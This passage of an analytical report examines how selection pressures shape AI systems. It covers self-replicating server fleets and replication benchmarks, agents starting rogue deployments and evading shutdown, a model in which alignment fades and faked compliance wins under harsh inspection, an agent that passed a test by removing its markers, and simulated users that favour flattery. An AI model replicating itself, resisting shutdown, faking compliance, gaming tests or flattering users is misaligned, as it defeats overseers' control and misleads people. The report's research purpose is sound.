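The income was also simulated, and the researchers set it at ten times the rent because their test network lost about half of the payments. They suspended the income when the fleet reached 60 servers and resumed it when the fleet fell to 40. The run therefore shows that the copying works when money is plentiful, but it gives no evidence that customers would supply that money. The fleet's storage cost €241 per terabyte per month, about ten times the commercial price, and the researchers expect demand mainly from users whose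 material other services won't host.

One trait, "caution", could change from parent to child. It set how many days of rent a server had to keep in reserve after paying for a copy, from 81 days for the least cautious to 114 for the most. After day 200, less cautious servers had about 50% more offspring per day while income was flowing. They also died slightly less often during the pauses, when caution should have helped. Dogariu and Pouwelse conclude that selection favoured low caution, probably because the pauses were too short to harm servers with small reserves.

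The make-up of the fleet complicates this conclusion. Between day 90 and day 450, the share of servers with middling caution fell from 43% to 16%, while the most cautious group grew to 43%, slightly more than the least cautious group's 40%. The researchers attribute the middle group's decline to selection, but mutation alone would have spread the population out from its single founder. Under the paper's mutation rule, it should have cut the middle group to about a third of the fleet. Chance could explain much of the remaining decline in one run with at most about 80 related servers, and a neutral condition would have shown how much.

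The fleet also remains partly under human control. Each server checks a shared code repository every minute and installs any new version without verifying who wrote it. Whoever controls the repository can therefore change the survival rule for every server, or shut the fleet down, with a single update.

### What copying tests have found

The servers copied a small program, whereas an AI agent that copies itself completely must also move and start its model. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) found that 11 of 32 systems could do this. The researchers provided the machines, and no system had to earn anything. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion.

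The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that success on tests of self-replication skills, including the institute's RepliBench benchmark, rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The institute describes the test environments as controlled and simplified, and had found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Pan and colleagues do report cases in which a system copied itself without being told to, but only in a staged scenario where it learned that people intended to shut it down. In 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reported that agents could also copy themselves onto machines they had broken into.

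Failed copying attempts affect the growth condition by raising the price of each working copy. If a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one, a 60% success rate raises that price from $500 to $833. In the $360 case, the expected number of copies then falls from 1.2 to 0.72. Better models will reduce this added expense, but they won't by themselves bring in customers.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gave some reason to think that autonomous replication was not imminent. Replication seemed to require tasks lasting weeks, while GPT-5 had a 50% success rate on software tasks that take a person about two hours and 17 minutes. By 2026, the length of tasks that agents could complete was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, agents would progress from GPT-5's level to tasks that take a 40-hour working week in about 16 months, or around the end of 2026. Task length is therefore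 a much weaker reason for reassurance than it was, although a business has to complete many such tasks in a row.

Agents' ability to earn enough to cover their expenses is less well tested. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, on which a leading agent completed 2.5% of the work to a professional standard. That result is from 2025, and agents have improved greatly since. But Qu and colleagues also point out that few benchmarks record both an agent's income and its expenses, so an agent can score well while losing money.

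| Step | What software has done | Where people are still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | Nothing before the first agent exists | They write the code, set the goal and fund the first wallet |
| Earning | Completed some paid tasks and traded | Most income still depends on people's decisions to pay |
| Renting | Paid for and renewed servers in simulation | They own the machines and can cancel a lease |
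| Copying | Installed agents and open-weight models on other machines | They can cut off agents that use a company's private model |
| Improving | Rewritten its own prompts and code | Companies train nearly all new base models |

An agent that buys access to a private model can copy its own prompts and memory but not the model's weights. If the company blocks its access, every copy stops working. Using an open-weight model avoids this dependence, but the UK AI Security Institute cites estimates that the best such models are four to eight months behind private ones. The agent and its copies must therefore use either a stronger model that a company can withdraw or a weaker one that earns less.

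### Malware and active defence

Sceptics of the ecosystem scenario that Müller and colleagues fear can point to computer viruses and worms, which have spread between machines for decades. Malware has been a costly nuisance, but defenders fix the weaknesses it uses and remove most copies. Most viruses don't mutate, so decades of removal have produced little evolution.

Shutdowns also harm paying agents more than they harm malware. A worm steals its computing, so each copy costs almost nothing, and the worm can persist even if defenders remove nearly all of its copies. An agent that spends $500 on each copy can't afford such losses. Doubling the monthly risk of shutdown from 10% to 20% reduces the expected number of copies in the $360 case from 1.2 to 0.6. An agent needs hosts, payment services and model providers, and each of them can raise that risk.

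Defenders are also likely to respond more strongly as a line grows. Suppose the monthly risk starts at 10% and rises by one percentage point for every 1,000 agents. If each agent has a surplus of $60, the population adds 12% a month before losses, so it stops growing at 2,000 agents, when the risk reaches 12%. This resembles malware that defenders contain but never eliminate. Qu and colleagues argue that central control affects how common such agents are but can't prevent them from existing. Many risks, though, depend mainly on how common the agents are.

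METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, reached a similar conclusion about agents inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, meaning copies running without permission, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against people actively trying to shut them down. For models from early 2026, the finding supports the sceptics, but it assumes that someone notices the deployment and responds, and stronger models have appeared since.

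Malware is a poor guide in one respect, because an AI agent can change its methods when they fail. Defences then also select for agents that can evade them. Boudry expects a lasting arms race, which seems a reasonable forecast while defenders have better models and can share what they learn. The balance would be worse for defenders if these agents could hide among millions of legitimate ones that also rent servers and make payments.

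### What selection favours when AI no longer needs people

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, dated November 2026, models mathematically what happens if such populations survive. A unit of AI can use all its resources to copy itself, or use some to provide a service to humans. Providing the service counts as "aligned" behaviour in the model, whatever the system's internal goals. Occasionally a failure hits a whole lineage at once, for example because all its members share a flaw, and humans help to rebuild the lineage.

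Helping humans reduces copying in normal times but can protect a lineage after a failure, provided humans prefer to rebuild the members that helped them. Let q be the chance of a failure in each AI generation, a the share of resources that helping costs, and s how often humans correctly tell helpful members from others. Let h be the lineage's own ability to rebuild, relative to what humans provide. If humans give no other rewards, selection favours a lineage in which the share of aligned behaviour is

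q/a − (1 − q)(1 − s + h)/(2s − 1)

with results below 0 counted as 0 and results above 1 as 1. The formula applies when s is above one half. If humans can't tell helpful members from the rest, selection favours no alignment at all.

With a 5% chance of failure, a 10% cost of helping and perfect human judgement, selection favours a helping share of 50% when the lineage can't rebuild itself. Never helping would end the lineage at the first failure, and always helping would give up too much growth in normal times. The favoured share falls to 26% if the lineage can do a quarter as much rebuilding as humans, and to zero if it can do slightly more than half as much. Selection can therefore eliminate helpfulness well before AI can rebuild as much as humans do.

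A growing AI population can have the same effect without any technical progress. If humans can repair only a fixed amount, each member gets less help as the population grows, so the lineage's own capacity matters more. In this version of the model, alignment eventually disappears when AI can keep growing without human repairs.

An agent that pays for its computing with customers' fees still needs people, so it is not independent in this sense. The model includes such rewards. Selection favours full alignment if (2s − 1) times the reward is at least equal to the resources used in helping, where s is the fraction of the time that customers judge correctly. If helping uses 10% of an agent's resources, customers who are right 95% of the time must add about 11% to those resources. Customers who are right only 60% of the time must add 50%. The incentive to help weakens when agents can support themselves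 by theft, or by payments that other agents make regardless of whether people benefit.

Harsher penalties don't necessarily favour real compliance. In one example, real compliance reduces an AI lineage's growth by 10%, faking it reduces growth by 15%, and inspectors are wrong one time in ten. If the penalty removes 30% of an offender's copies, real compliance grows fastest. At 90%, the fakers grow faster, because inspectors never penalise them but still punish some honest systems by mistake. Real compliance grows fastest only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%.

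Alignment that humans have established through control can fade so slowly once control ends that an observer could watch for decades and conclude it was permanent. In three simulated cases, selection eventually reduced the aligned share to between 20% and 48%. After 50 AI generations, which the model equates with one human generation, the average share was still at least 87%. The median time to come within five percentage points of the final value ranged from 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human ones.

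The fading is slow partly because humans in these cases still favoured helpful AI after control ended. If humans instead helped every system equally and alignment reduced growth by 5%, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed systems would fall by about 92% in 50 generations. The model also treats each generation as a training and deployment cycle of three months to a year, whereas agents that copied themselves every week would pass through 600 generations in under 12 years. This conversion is rough because the model sets per-generation values for the risk of failure and the growth lost by helping, and both would probably change if generations were shorter.

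## Simulated users and buyers as stand-ins for real ones

Experimenters can copy a bankruptcy rule exactly, because a program only has to subtract an agent's costs from its balance, but users who choose between chatbots are much harder to copy. El and Zou used language models as the audience, and Zhang and colleagues chose how many of their simulated users wanted validation. Whether such results apply to real products depends on how closely the simulated users' choices match those of real people.

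### Why laboratories replace people

An experiment with 20 variants, 100 conversations per variant in each round, and 25 rounds needs 50,000 conversations. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid about $10,000 for 909 conversations between people and chatbots, or about $11 each. At that price, one run of the experiment would cost $550,000. Their simulated users cost less than 3% as much as real ones.

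Simulated users are also preferable on ethical grounds, because selection may produce a harmful variant and whoever rates it has to talk to it. Williams and colleagues' model encouraged drug use, which was acceptable only because all its users were simulated.

### Errors that reverse selection

A simulated user has to make the same mistakes as the person it replaces. Flattery and false promises spread because people reward them. A simulated user that recognized flattery would select against it, and researchers might wrongly conclude that real users do too.

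A high rate of agreement with people doesn't rule this out. Chatbots A and B from the Price equation example again start with half the traffic each. A agrees with false statements 10% of the time, and B 30%. Users compare the two chatbots' answers 100 times. In 80 comparisons neither answer flatters, and each chatbot wins 40. In the other 20, B's answer flatters and A's is candid, and people choose B's answer 14 times. A simulator makes the same choice as people in 90 of the 100 comparisons, but all ten of its errors are in comparisons where people chose the flattering answer. In the table, each chatbot's next share of traffic is assumed to equal its share of wins.

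| Who chooses | Flattering answers chosen, out of 20 | B's wins, out of 100 | Average false agreement, next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14 | 54 | 20.8% |
| Simulator with errors on flattery | 4 | 44 | 18.8% |
| Simulator with errors at random | About 13 | About 53 | 20.6% |

False agreement starts at 20%, so people push it up and the first simulator pushes it down. The Price equation explains why. If e is the simulator's error in assigning fitness, the selection term becomes

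Cov(w + e, z) = Cov(w, z) + Cov(e, z)

People's choices contribute +0.8 points, and errors concentrated on flattery contribute −2.0. Errors that are equally likely on every choice only weaken selection slightly.

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, give the same warning about social science. They cite a simulation in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, but an estimate based on them was off by roughly 30%. The estimate's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

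People's taste for flattery is hard to simulate because it varies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human choices between chatbot answers. The answers people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The pressure towards agreement depended on the subject, whether the user's claim was valid, how open the user was to correction, and how the choices were collected.

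Simulated users need to match people's ratings of flattery as well as their rankings. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, found that language models ranked five levels of validation in the same order as people but calibrated their ratings differently. Trust was highest at intermediate levels of validation. If simulated users tolerate more flattery than people do before objecting, selection will increase flattery beyond the level at which real users would have stopped it.

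### The Picbreeder replication

Picbreeder, a website launched in 2008, let people breed images by choosing the ones they liked, with no goal set by anyone. A small neural network computed the colours of each image. Users picked an image, saw mutated versions, chose which to breed from, and eventually published a favourite for others to breed further.

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) replaced the users with vision-language models, which process images as well as text. In each session, an agent started from a published image or a random set and chose parents from 15 images at a time for 20 generations. Agents that could choose when to publish did so almost at once, so the researchers fixed the session length close to the human average. They ran 2,000 sessions per experiment and compared the results with the 9,758 images in the human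 record.

The agents kept returning to the same few parents and published dozens of near-copies. They also made smaller leaps than people did. One human line of descent went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car, while the agents reached a car through an abstract bird, a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament. The agents favoured the same starting images even when the researchers replaced every choice within a session with a random one.

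A little randomness made the images more varied, but too much made them less recognisable. Agents did better when they saw their previous step than when they saw no earlier steps, but showing them ten steps led several runs to fill up with soda cans. Variety increased most when agents had different personalities, written by a language model. In the table, higher figures mean a wider range of images or a family tree with more even branches.

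| Who chooses | Range of meanings | Visual range | Balance of family tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents without personalities | 0.696 | 0.614 | 0.235 |
| Agents with 10 personalities | 0.698 | 0.605 | 0.373 |
| Agents with 1,000 personalities | 0.734 | 0.665 | 0.476 |
| People | 0.730 | 0.681 | 0.363 |
| Random choice | 0.692 | 0.612 | 0.540 |

With 1,000 personalities, the agents matched people on the range of meanings, but 10–20% of their images were busy, mostly grey patterns that nobody could interpret. Earle and colleagues suspect that these patterns fool the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the agents' choices and also wrote the captions used to score meaning, so an image that fooled it could have raised the score too. Using ten personalities produced the family tree closest to the human one but did little to widen the range of images.

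*The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, a summary by Sakana AI, whose researchers took part, reports that people were still better than the AI at recognising a lucky accident, refining it and then making a larger leap.

In a selection experiment, a thousand copies of one model may therefore behave more like a single selector than a thousand users, and the population may lose variety too quickly. A newer model won't necessarily help, since Gemini 3 Pro did worse here than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

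### Simulated users in conversation

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, then gave the same roles to 31 language models. They measured similarity to the human players on an index from 0 to 100 that combines behaviour, ratings and outcomes. The best model scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. The customer-service agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers tended to give all the details at once and seldom showed anger. Because the people were also playing roles, real customers may differ even more from the simulated ones.

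*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared seven simulators with 1,000 logged conversations and found similar biases. Simulated users gave much more positive feedback than real users and caused fewer misunderstandings. UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages, behaved most like real users, though some of the comparison data came from the same collection as its training data. UserLM scored only 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' tasks, so a simulator that is realistic in one setting may be poor in another.

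Dou and colleagues report more encouraging results. They gave each simulated user a profile of a real person's knowledge, preferences or writing habits, and the simulated users' ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.77 for maths tutoring and 0.70 for writing documents. These correlations are between averages over groups of conversations, because individuals often disagree. Two people who wrote about the same topic with the same assistant rated the interaction differently 78.5% of the time. The nine assistants tested also differed widely, from small models to GPT-4o, whereas an evolution experiment often has to distinguish variants that differ by one sentence in a prompt.

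If simulated users are equally generous to every variant, selection becomes weaker but keeps its direction. A more serious problem is that the variant can change who the simulated user is. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. If the coach uses technical language, the model simulating the man may start to play a serious athlete, and if the coach speaks generally, it may play someone less active. One coach could then win because its simulated client had become easier to please.

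Lin and colleagues detect this drift by asking simulated users about traits that a conversation should not change, such as race. Specifying more of the user's relevant traits at the start reduces the drift, but adding less relevant traits sometimes makes it worse.

### Simulated buyers

Language models can be good at predicting what people say they would buy. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) tested its method on 57 surveys about personal care products, with 9,300 human responses. The method reached 90% of the reliability that people show when they answer the same survey twice. The surveys measured intentions rather than purchases, and the researchers work for a consumer-goods company and a consultancy.

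*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) uses 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, along with payment records showing that 793 of the customers paid. Chen gave a simulator the beginning of a real conversation and compared its next message with the customer's actual reply.

The simulator closely matched real customers who eventually paid. Among customers who did not pay, 25.1% of real messages expressed resistance, but only 13.5% of simulated ones did. Where a real customer wrote "Busy", the simulated one asked about the price. After a sales pitch, 45% of real customers and 75% of simulated ones seemed to be considering the purchase. Selection by these simulated customers would therefore favour agents that keep pitching to people who want to leave.

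Telling the simulator that it could lose interest almost removed the average error, but the simulator then resisted too much when playing people who had paid. The gap between the errors for payers and non-payers hardly changed, so a researcher who checked only the average would have wrongly thought the problem was solved.

Simulated buyers can also be too rational. In a simulated market described in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), delivery times revealed how many earlier customers had bought a product. Unlike human participants, Llama-70B tended to ignore those customers' decisions. An experiment with such buyers would underestimate how far an early lead in sales or downloads can grow by itself.

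Hut and Masoero (2026) simulated 67 past marketing tests from a large online shop in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* Their agents predicted the direction of the effect 70% of the time. Always predicting a positive effect would have been right 57% of the time, and they estimate that repeating a real test would reproduce its direction only 69% of the time. With real results this noisy, 70% isn't clear evidence that the simulation works. The simulation also greatly exaggerated effect sizes, although calibrating it on customers' earlier behaviour cut the squared error about 77-fold in 16 of the tests. Without such a correction, the exaggerated effects could make simulated selection much faster than real selection.

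### Replaying logged choices

Records of past choices contain mistakes real people made, and using them exposes nobody to a new variant. But they include reactions only to replies people received. Suppose an old chatbot picked at random from ten possible replies at each turn, and a new variant chooses from the same ten. The chance that a logged conversation matches the new variant's choices for five turns is one in 100,000. A log of a million conversations would contain about ten usable ones, and none if the variant wrote a reply outside those ten.

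Researchers can instead train a simulator on the log. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025) found that training a model on real shoppers' clicks made it substantially better at predicting their next action. Tang, Mi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Faithful Simulation of Human Shopping Behavior* that a model trained to imitate one action at a time may still browse too much or too little over a whole session. They used 5,274 real sessions and rewarded their simulator for making whole sessions realistic. After many generations, selection may produce answers unlike any in the log, and even a well-trained simulator would have to guess how people would react to them.

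Researchers can use a log that follows the same people for months to tell whether those people came to depend on the old chatbot, but not whether a new variant would make them more dependent.

### Correcting the simulator with human panels

A small panel of people can judge some of the comparisons that the simulator has judged. Researchers then use the difference to correct the simulator's result:

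corrected result = simulated result on all comparisons + (human result − simulated result) on the panel's comparisons

In the flattery example, B wins 44% of comparisons in the simulator, but the panel would show that people choose B ten points more often. The correction raises B's win rate to 54%, so selection favors B, as people do.

Detecting that B wins 54% of comparisons rather than half takes about 1,200 human choices without simulation, at 5% significance and 80% power. With unlimited simulated choices and the same 90% agreement, it takes about 440 human choices. Savings have been smaller in practice. Hullman and colleagues cite a study in which adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones made the estimate only as precise as 11,275 human decisions would have.

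A correction also goes out of date. The survivors of each round include variants that happened to benefit from the simulator's errors, so a panel's judgments of the first generation may not apply well to the twentieth. Researchers therefore need new panels of people at intervals to judge the current survivors. Zhou and colleagues recommend improving a simulator with one set of human conversations and testing it with another, and checking with people whether the ranking of agents stays the same.

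Panels usually judge short sessions, and some harms don't appear in them. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) tested chatbots with different instructions. Under pressure from a user, a chatbot told to be objective was accurate 81.9% of the time, while a strongly sycophantic one was accurate 8.7% of the time. Yet when people used the chatbots for writing, the quality of the final texts did not differ significantly. Dependence is even harder for a panel to detect, because it develops over weeks or months of use.

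### Live tests with consent

Only a live test can measure how a new variant affects real people's habits, relationships and later regrets. A simulated user comes back on day 30 only if a researcher wrote a rule that makes it come back, so any dependence on the AI that appears in a simulation reflects the researcher's assumptions.

Live tests are too slow to select variants in every generation. Twenty-five rounds based on 30-day retention would take just over two years, and six-month rounds would take more than 12. Researchers could instead evolve variants with a simulator, screen a few from the first and last generations, and have volunteers use them, unchanged, for several months. This would show whether the evolved variants cause more dependence, but not how selection would have gone if dependence had helped variants survive.

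Asking for consent can also change the result, because people who know that a chatbot may flatter them will probably be on their guard. A vaguer description avoids this but withholds something they might want to know before agreeing. The customers in Chen's data knew they were talking to an AI and had accepted the service's terms, and Chen analysed only past conversations. Accepting those terms does not amount to agreeing to talk to a chatbot that researchers expect to become manipulative.

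An independent monitor with the power to stop the test would reduce the risk, as would excluding especially vulnerable people. But vulnerable users, like the 2% who rewarded harmful encouragement in Williams and colleagues' experiment, may drive the selection. Researchers could simulate this group, but Liu and colleagues warn that simulations can turn marginalised people into caricatures, and without real participants nobody could check whether that had happened.

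## Which features of a regime an experiment must reproduce

No laboratory can fully reproduce a commercial regime, which involves real customers, real money and months of use. The features researchers can safely leave out depend on what they want to conclude.

### Four kinds of claim

An evolution experiment can support four kinds of claim, and each needs more realism than the one before it.

1. An effect can occur. For example, selecting chatbots on user ratings can increase false agreement. One set of conditions that produces the effect is enough, however artificial, as long as a neutral condition rules out drift.
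2. A regime pushes in a certain direction. For example, selecting on 30-day retention raises false agreement and does not lower it. The experiment has to get the sign of the link between success and harm right, so its selectors must make the mistakes real ones make, and its variants must differ in the ways real ones differ.
3. The change has a certain speed, such as one percentage point per release. The sizes now have to be right as well as the signs, including how strong selection is and how often new variants appear.
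4. Harm is likely in a named deployment. This requires facts about that deployment, and no laboratory can generate them.

Suppose a harmful trait spreads in 80% of laboratory runs. If a company's regime is identical except that its reviewers would stop the trait in 75% of those cases, the risk there is 20%. The experiment can measure how often the trait spreads without reviewers, but only the company's own records can show how often its reviewers would stop it.

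Biologists face the same limit. *Climate change, adaptation, and phenotypic plasticity* explains that an experiment can isolate the effect of a factor such as warming, but can't prove what caused a change in natural populations. The cause is less uncertain if the experimental response is consistent across replicates and closely resembles the change in nature.

### What laboratory evolution has predicted

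In February 1988 Richard Lenski put 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, all of the same genotype, into flasks with a little glucose. Every day his laboratory moved 1% of each population to a fresh flask. In the interview *From Here to Eternity* (Fox and Lenski, 2015), Lenski explains that he kept the environment simple to avoid complications. He gave all 12 populations the same treatment because he wanted to know how repeatable evolution is, and a second treatment would have left only six populations in each.

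Despite this simplicity, the results were hard to predict. According to *Microbial Experimental Evolution*, the bacteria were still adapting after 61,500 generations, although a biologist of 20 years earlier might have expected them to reach their best possible fitness within a few thousand. One population also began to feed on citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't do when oxygen is present. Lenski's team had frozen samples every 500 generations, so his student Zachary Blount could restart thousands of populations from different points in that history to test whether the ability could have arisen at any time or needed earlier mutations. AI researchers can run such replays more easily, because they can store every prompt or set of weights exactly.

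Drug resistance is a better test of how well laboratory results carry over than Lenski's flasks, which don't represent any particular place outside the laboratory. Researchers can compare the resistant mutants they evolve with those found in patients. The drug isoniazid needs KatG, an enzyme in tuberculosis bacteria, to kill them. *How Mycobacterium tuberculosis drug resistance has shaped anti-tubercular drug discovery* reports that bacteria in the laboratory most often become resistant by losing KatG activity completely, which also makes them worse at causing disease. In patients, mutations that only reduce the enzyme's activity are more common, probably because losing it harms bacteria less in a dish, where they don't have to survive in a host. But *Deciphering drug resistance in Mycobacterium tuberculosis using whole-genome sequencing* reports that the reasons for such mismatches in general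 are largely unknown, and cites studies suggesting that mutation rates don't explain them.

Other predictions have been partly right, more often about the gene than about the exact mutation. *Bedaquiline- and clofazimine- selected Mycobacterium tuberculosis mutants* collected 202 mutations from patients whose bacteria had become less susceptible to the tuberculosis drugs bedaquiline, clofazimine or both. Of these, 180 were in the gene Rv0678, which was also the main source of resistance in the laboratory. Only 20 of the 202 mutations had also appeared in the laboratory. In *Directed evolution of the pathogenic mold Aspergillus fumigatus*, several genes that mutated in the laboratory were also mutated more often in resistant samples from patients, but none of the exact variants matched.

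An experiment can also predict evolution correctly but get the resulting harm wrong. *Parallel evolution of Pseudomonas aeruginosa phage resistance and virulence loss* compared bacteria in a human nose with bacteria in a laboratory after treatment with phages, which are viruses that attack bacteria. Resistance to the phages reached similar levels in both places. But the bacteria died out in the nose and survived in the laboratory, so the experiment predicted the wrong result for the treatment.

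Similarly, an experiment on chatbots might correctly predict that users' ratings favour flattery, but not the wording of the winning prompt or how many people it will hurt.

### Who decides which animals breed

*Fast Phenotypic and Genetic Changes in Life History and Mortality* (Diaz Pauli, Mach and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of selection experiment. In an artificial selection experiment, the researcher decides which individuals breed. In a natural selection experiment, which can also take place in a laboratory, the researcher changes one condition and the environment determines which individuals breed. An AI researcher who ranks prompts and copies the best is running an artificial selection experiment, while one who sets prices, gives agents wallets and then does not intervene is running something closer to a natural selection experiment.

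Diaz Pauli and colleagues kept nine populations of guppies for a decade to study the effects of fishing. During the harvest phases they removed mostly large fish from three populations, small fish from three others, and fish of any size from the rest. The guppies lived in mixed-age groups and could breed repeatedly, whereas in most earlier experiments each fish could breed only once.

When the researchers removed large fish, the guppies evolved towards smaller size and earlier maturity, as in earlier experiments. But their fecundity was higher on some measures, whereas the earlier results had been lower, unchanged or mixed. Researchers had also concluded from artificial selection experiments that removing large fish reduces the total weight of the catch, but here it increased. The simpler design of the earlier experiments let fish breed only once, which removed the trade-off between offspring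 now and offspring later that shaped these traits.

This matters for AI experiments because the most important harms are often side effects. When a company selects for retention or low cost, it also gets false agreement or wrong answers. If AI systems are like the guppies, a simple experiment will reproduce the selected trait more reliably than the side effects. Agents that give wrong answers nine times out of ten, like those in Pilgrim and colleagues' token market, may be like tuberculosis mutants without KatG, successful only where the missing ability isn't needed.

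The guppies also show how a control can fail. Even removing fish at random favours those that breed early, because it lowers every adult's chance of breeding again. Random removal would have a similar effect on AI agents that must save money or build up a memory before they can be copied. Random removal is safer when an agent's age doesn't affect its chance of becoming a parent, as in Pilgrim and colleagues' neutral condition.

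### The gap between the measure and the harm

Any experiment on harmful side effects needs a score that decides which variants continue and a separate record of harm that does not feed into the score. Researchers can invent the relationship between harm and the score if they only want to prove that an effect can occur, but to learn which way a real regime pushes systems, they have to reproduce how often harm affects the score in that regime, for example because an injured user leaves.

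An automatic score can have such a gap too. Lo and Zhao report that one agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive got a perfect score on a test for fabricated tool use by removing the markers the test relied on. An experimenter who recorded only the score would have counted this as a success.

The smaller the gap between the evaluator's target and the behaviour that maximises growth, the longer an experiment has to run. Suppose a lineage in Lo and Zhao's model grows fastest if its members choose one of two actions 60% of the time, but an evaluator rewards choosing it 50% of the time. By their formula, selection on real outcomes eventually takes about 114 generations to remove 99% of the remaining loss in growth. If the evaluator's target is 58%, it takes about 2,800. In both cases, an experiment of 25 rounds would show the move towards the wrong target but miss most of the correction.

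Measuring average harm is also not enough. Harris shows that if possible damage has no limit, catastrophic outcomes can occur even when a population reaches the highest possible fitness and fitness is correlated with usefulness. Researchers should therefore record the worst outcomes separately, using tests designed to provoke them.

The selector's errors matter for the same reason as the gap. An invented user who likes flattery is enough to show that flattery can spread. A claim about the direction of selection requires errors that favour the same trait as real people's errors, because a simulator that is usually right can still reverse that direction. The errors must be the right size if the experiment is meant to show how fast a trait spreads.

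### Filters in sequence

A real release passes through several filters, and an experiment that reproduces only the last one starts with the wrong variants. For example, if safety tests have removed the crudely flattering versions of a model, the A/B test that follows compares candid versions with subtly flattering ones. Researchers can skip the earlier filters in the first round if they draw their variants from models that have already passed them, but new variants in later rounds must go through those filters too.

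A filter can also block a trait without acting on it directly, by removing the variants that would have preceded it. *Simulating the host niche* (Hernandez-Bird and Meirelles, 2026) describes experiments that passed the bacterium *Acinetobacter baumannii* through the lungs of mice treated with an antibiotic. In mice with weakened immune systems, mutants that merely tolerated the drug spread first, and fully resistant ones later replaced them. In mice with healthy immune systems, the immune response stopped the tolerant mutants from spreading, and resistance never took over.

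Similarly, if strongly manipulative prompts arise mostly by rewording mildly manipulative ones, a reviewer who rejects the mild ones could prevent the strong ones without ever seeing them. An experiment without the reviewer would show that strong manipulation can evolve, but it would give the wrong direction of evolution for a regime that has one.

Filters change over time, too. According to *Bacteria under antibiotic attack*, a fixed dose of an antibiotic mostly produces weak resistance, because one mutation is enough to relieve the pressure. Raising the dose gradually keeps up the pressure, so mutations accumulate until the bacteria are highly resistant. Developers keep up the pressure in a similar way when they make a safety test harder each time a model passes it. An experiment with a fixed test may therefore underestimate how good models could become at passing tests without being safe.

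However, raising the dose doesn't always produce strong resistance. Hernandez-Bird and Meirelles cite work in which researchers treated infected mice with rising doses of levofloxacin for 30 passages, and strongly resistant pneumococci never emerged because the necessary mutations impaired the bacteria too much in a living animal. In the AI experiment, evasion likewise needs to carry a realistic disadvantage, such as worse performance on ordinary tasks.

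### Where new variants come from

Random mutation is a poor model of product development because engineers aim their changes at a goal. An AI agent that modifies itself may also try several changes and keep the best. Lo and Zhao call evolution Darwinian when it works by selection alone, Lamarckian when learning is also inherited, and agent-directed when agents also search among modifications.

In the main example, the long-run rate at which a population eliminates lost growth is 0.16 per generation under selection alone, 0.21 with inherited learning and 0.82 when each agent also tries one modification per generation. Trying more modifications has a limited effect, because each can close at most half of the remaining gap, so even an unlimited number could not raise the rate above 1.60. An experimenter who wants the right speed should therefore decide how variants arise before deciding how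 many there are.

Lo and Zhao assume that every attempted change moves towards the target. Harris assumes much less, and successors in his model can be worse than the programs that designed them. A program's long-term success then depends on its whole lineage, so a program with a low score today may eventually win by designing better successors. If agents in an experiment design their own replacements, researchers need to follow lineages for many rounds, because the program that ranks highest after one round may not win in the long run.

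The size of each change also matters. Harris reviews a biological model called survival of the flattest, in which a very fit design loses to a less fit one because its mutated offspring do badly. By his formula, with two dimensions of variation, a design that tolerates changes about as large as a typical mutation keeps 38% of its fitness advantage. A design that tolerates changes ten times as large keeps 90%, so the second design wins even if its peak fitness is half as high.

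An experiment could give distorted results if it rewords prompts whenever it copies them. A manipulative phrase that works only in its exact wording would soon disappear in the laboratory, but a company that copies its best prompt word for word would keep it.

To support a claim about which traits a regime favours, an experiment most needs to reproduce the range of variants available. Selection can't favour a warm and candid chatbot if every warm variant in the experiment also flatters. Researchers who want to know what a real company's regime favours should ask engineers to write some of the variants, including some that try to separate the popular trait from the harmful one. If all of these attempts fail, that is also a result worth reporting.

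### Dying out or leaving fewer copies

Regimes also differ in how a variant loses, and this can determine which variant wins. A self-funded agent disappears when its money runs out, while an unpopular chatbot version may keep running with a smaller share of users.

Suppose one agent earns $10 every month. Another has a one-in-five chance each month of losing $150 and otherwise earns $60, for an average profit of $18. If a company gives each agent new copies in proportion to its average profit, the risky agent spreads. Now suppose instead that each agent starts with $100, and any agent whose balance falls below zero is removed and replaced by a copy of a randomly chosen survivor. The steady agent then has the advantage, because about a fifth of the risky agents fail in the first month and no steady agent ever does. A bankruptcy rule therefore selects against rare large losses, which selection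 on average profit can miss.

Agents that understand their situation may also behave differently under threat. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) put 16 Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents on a grid where they could gather food, trade and attack one another. An agent that ran out of food died. In another version, half the agents could propose reproduction and the other half could accept or refuse.

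| | Competition to survive | Competition to reproduce |
|---|---|---|
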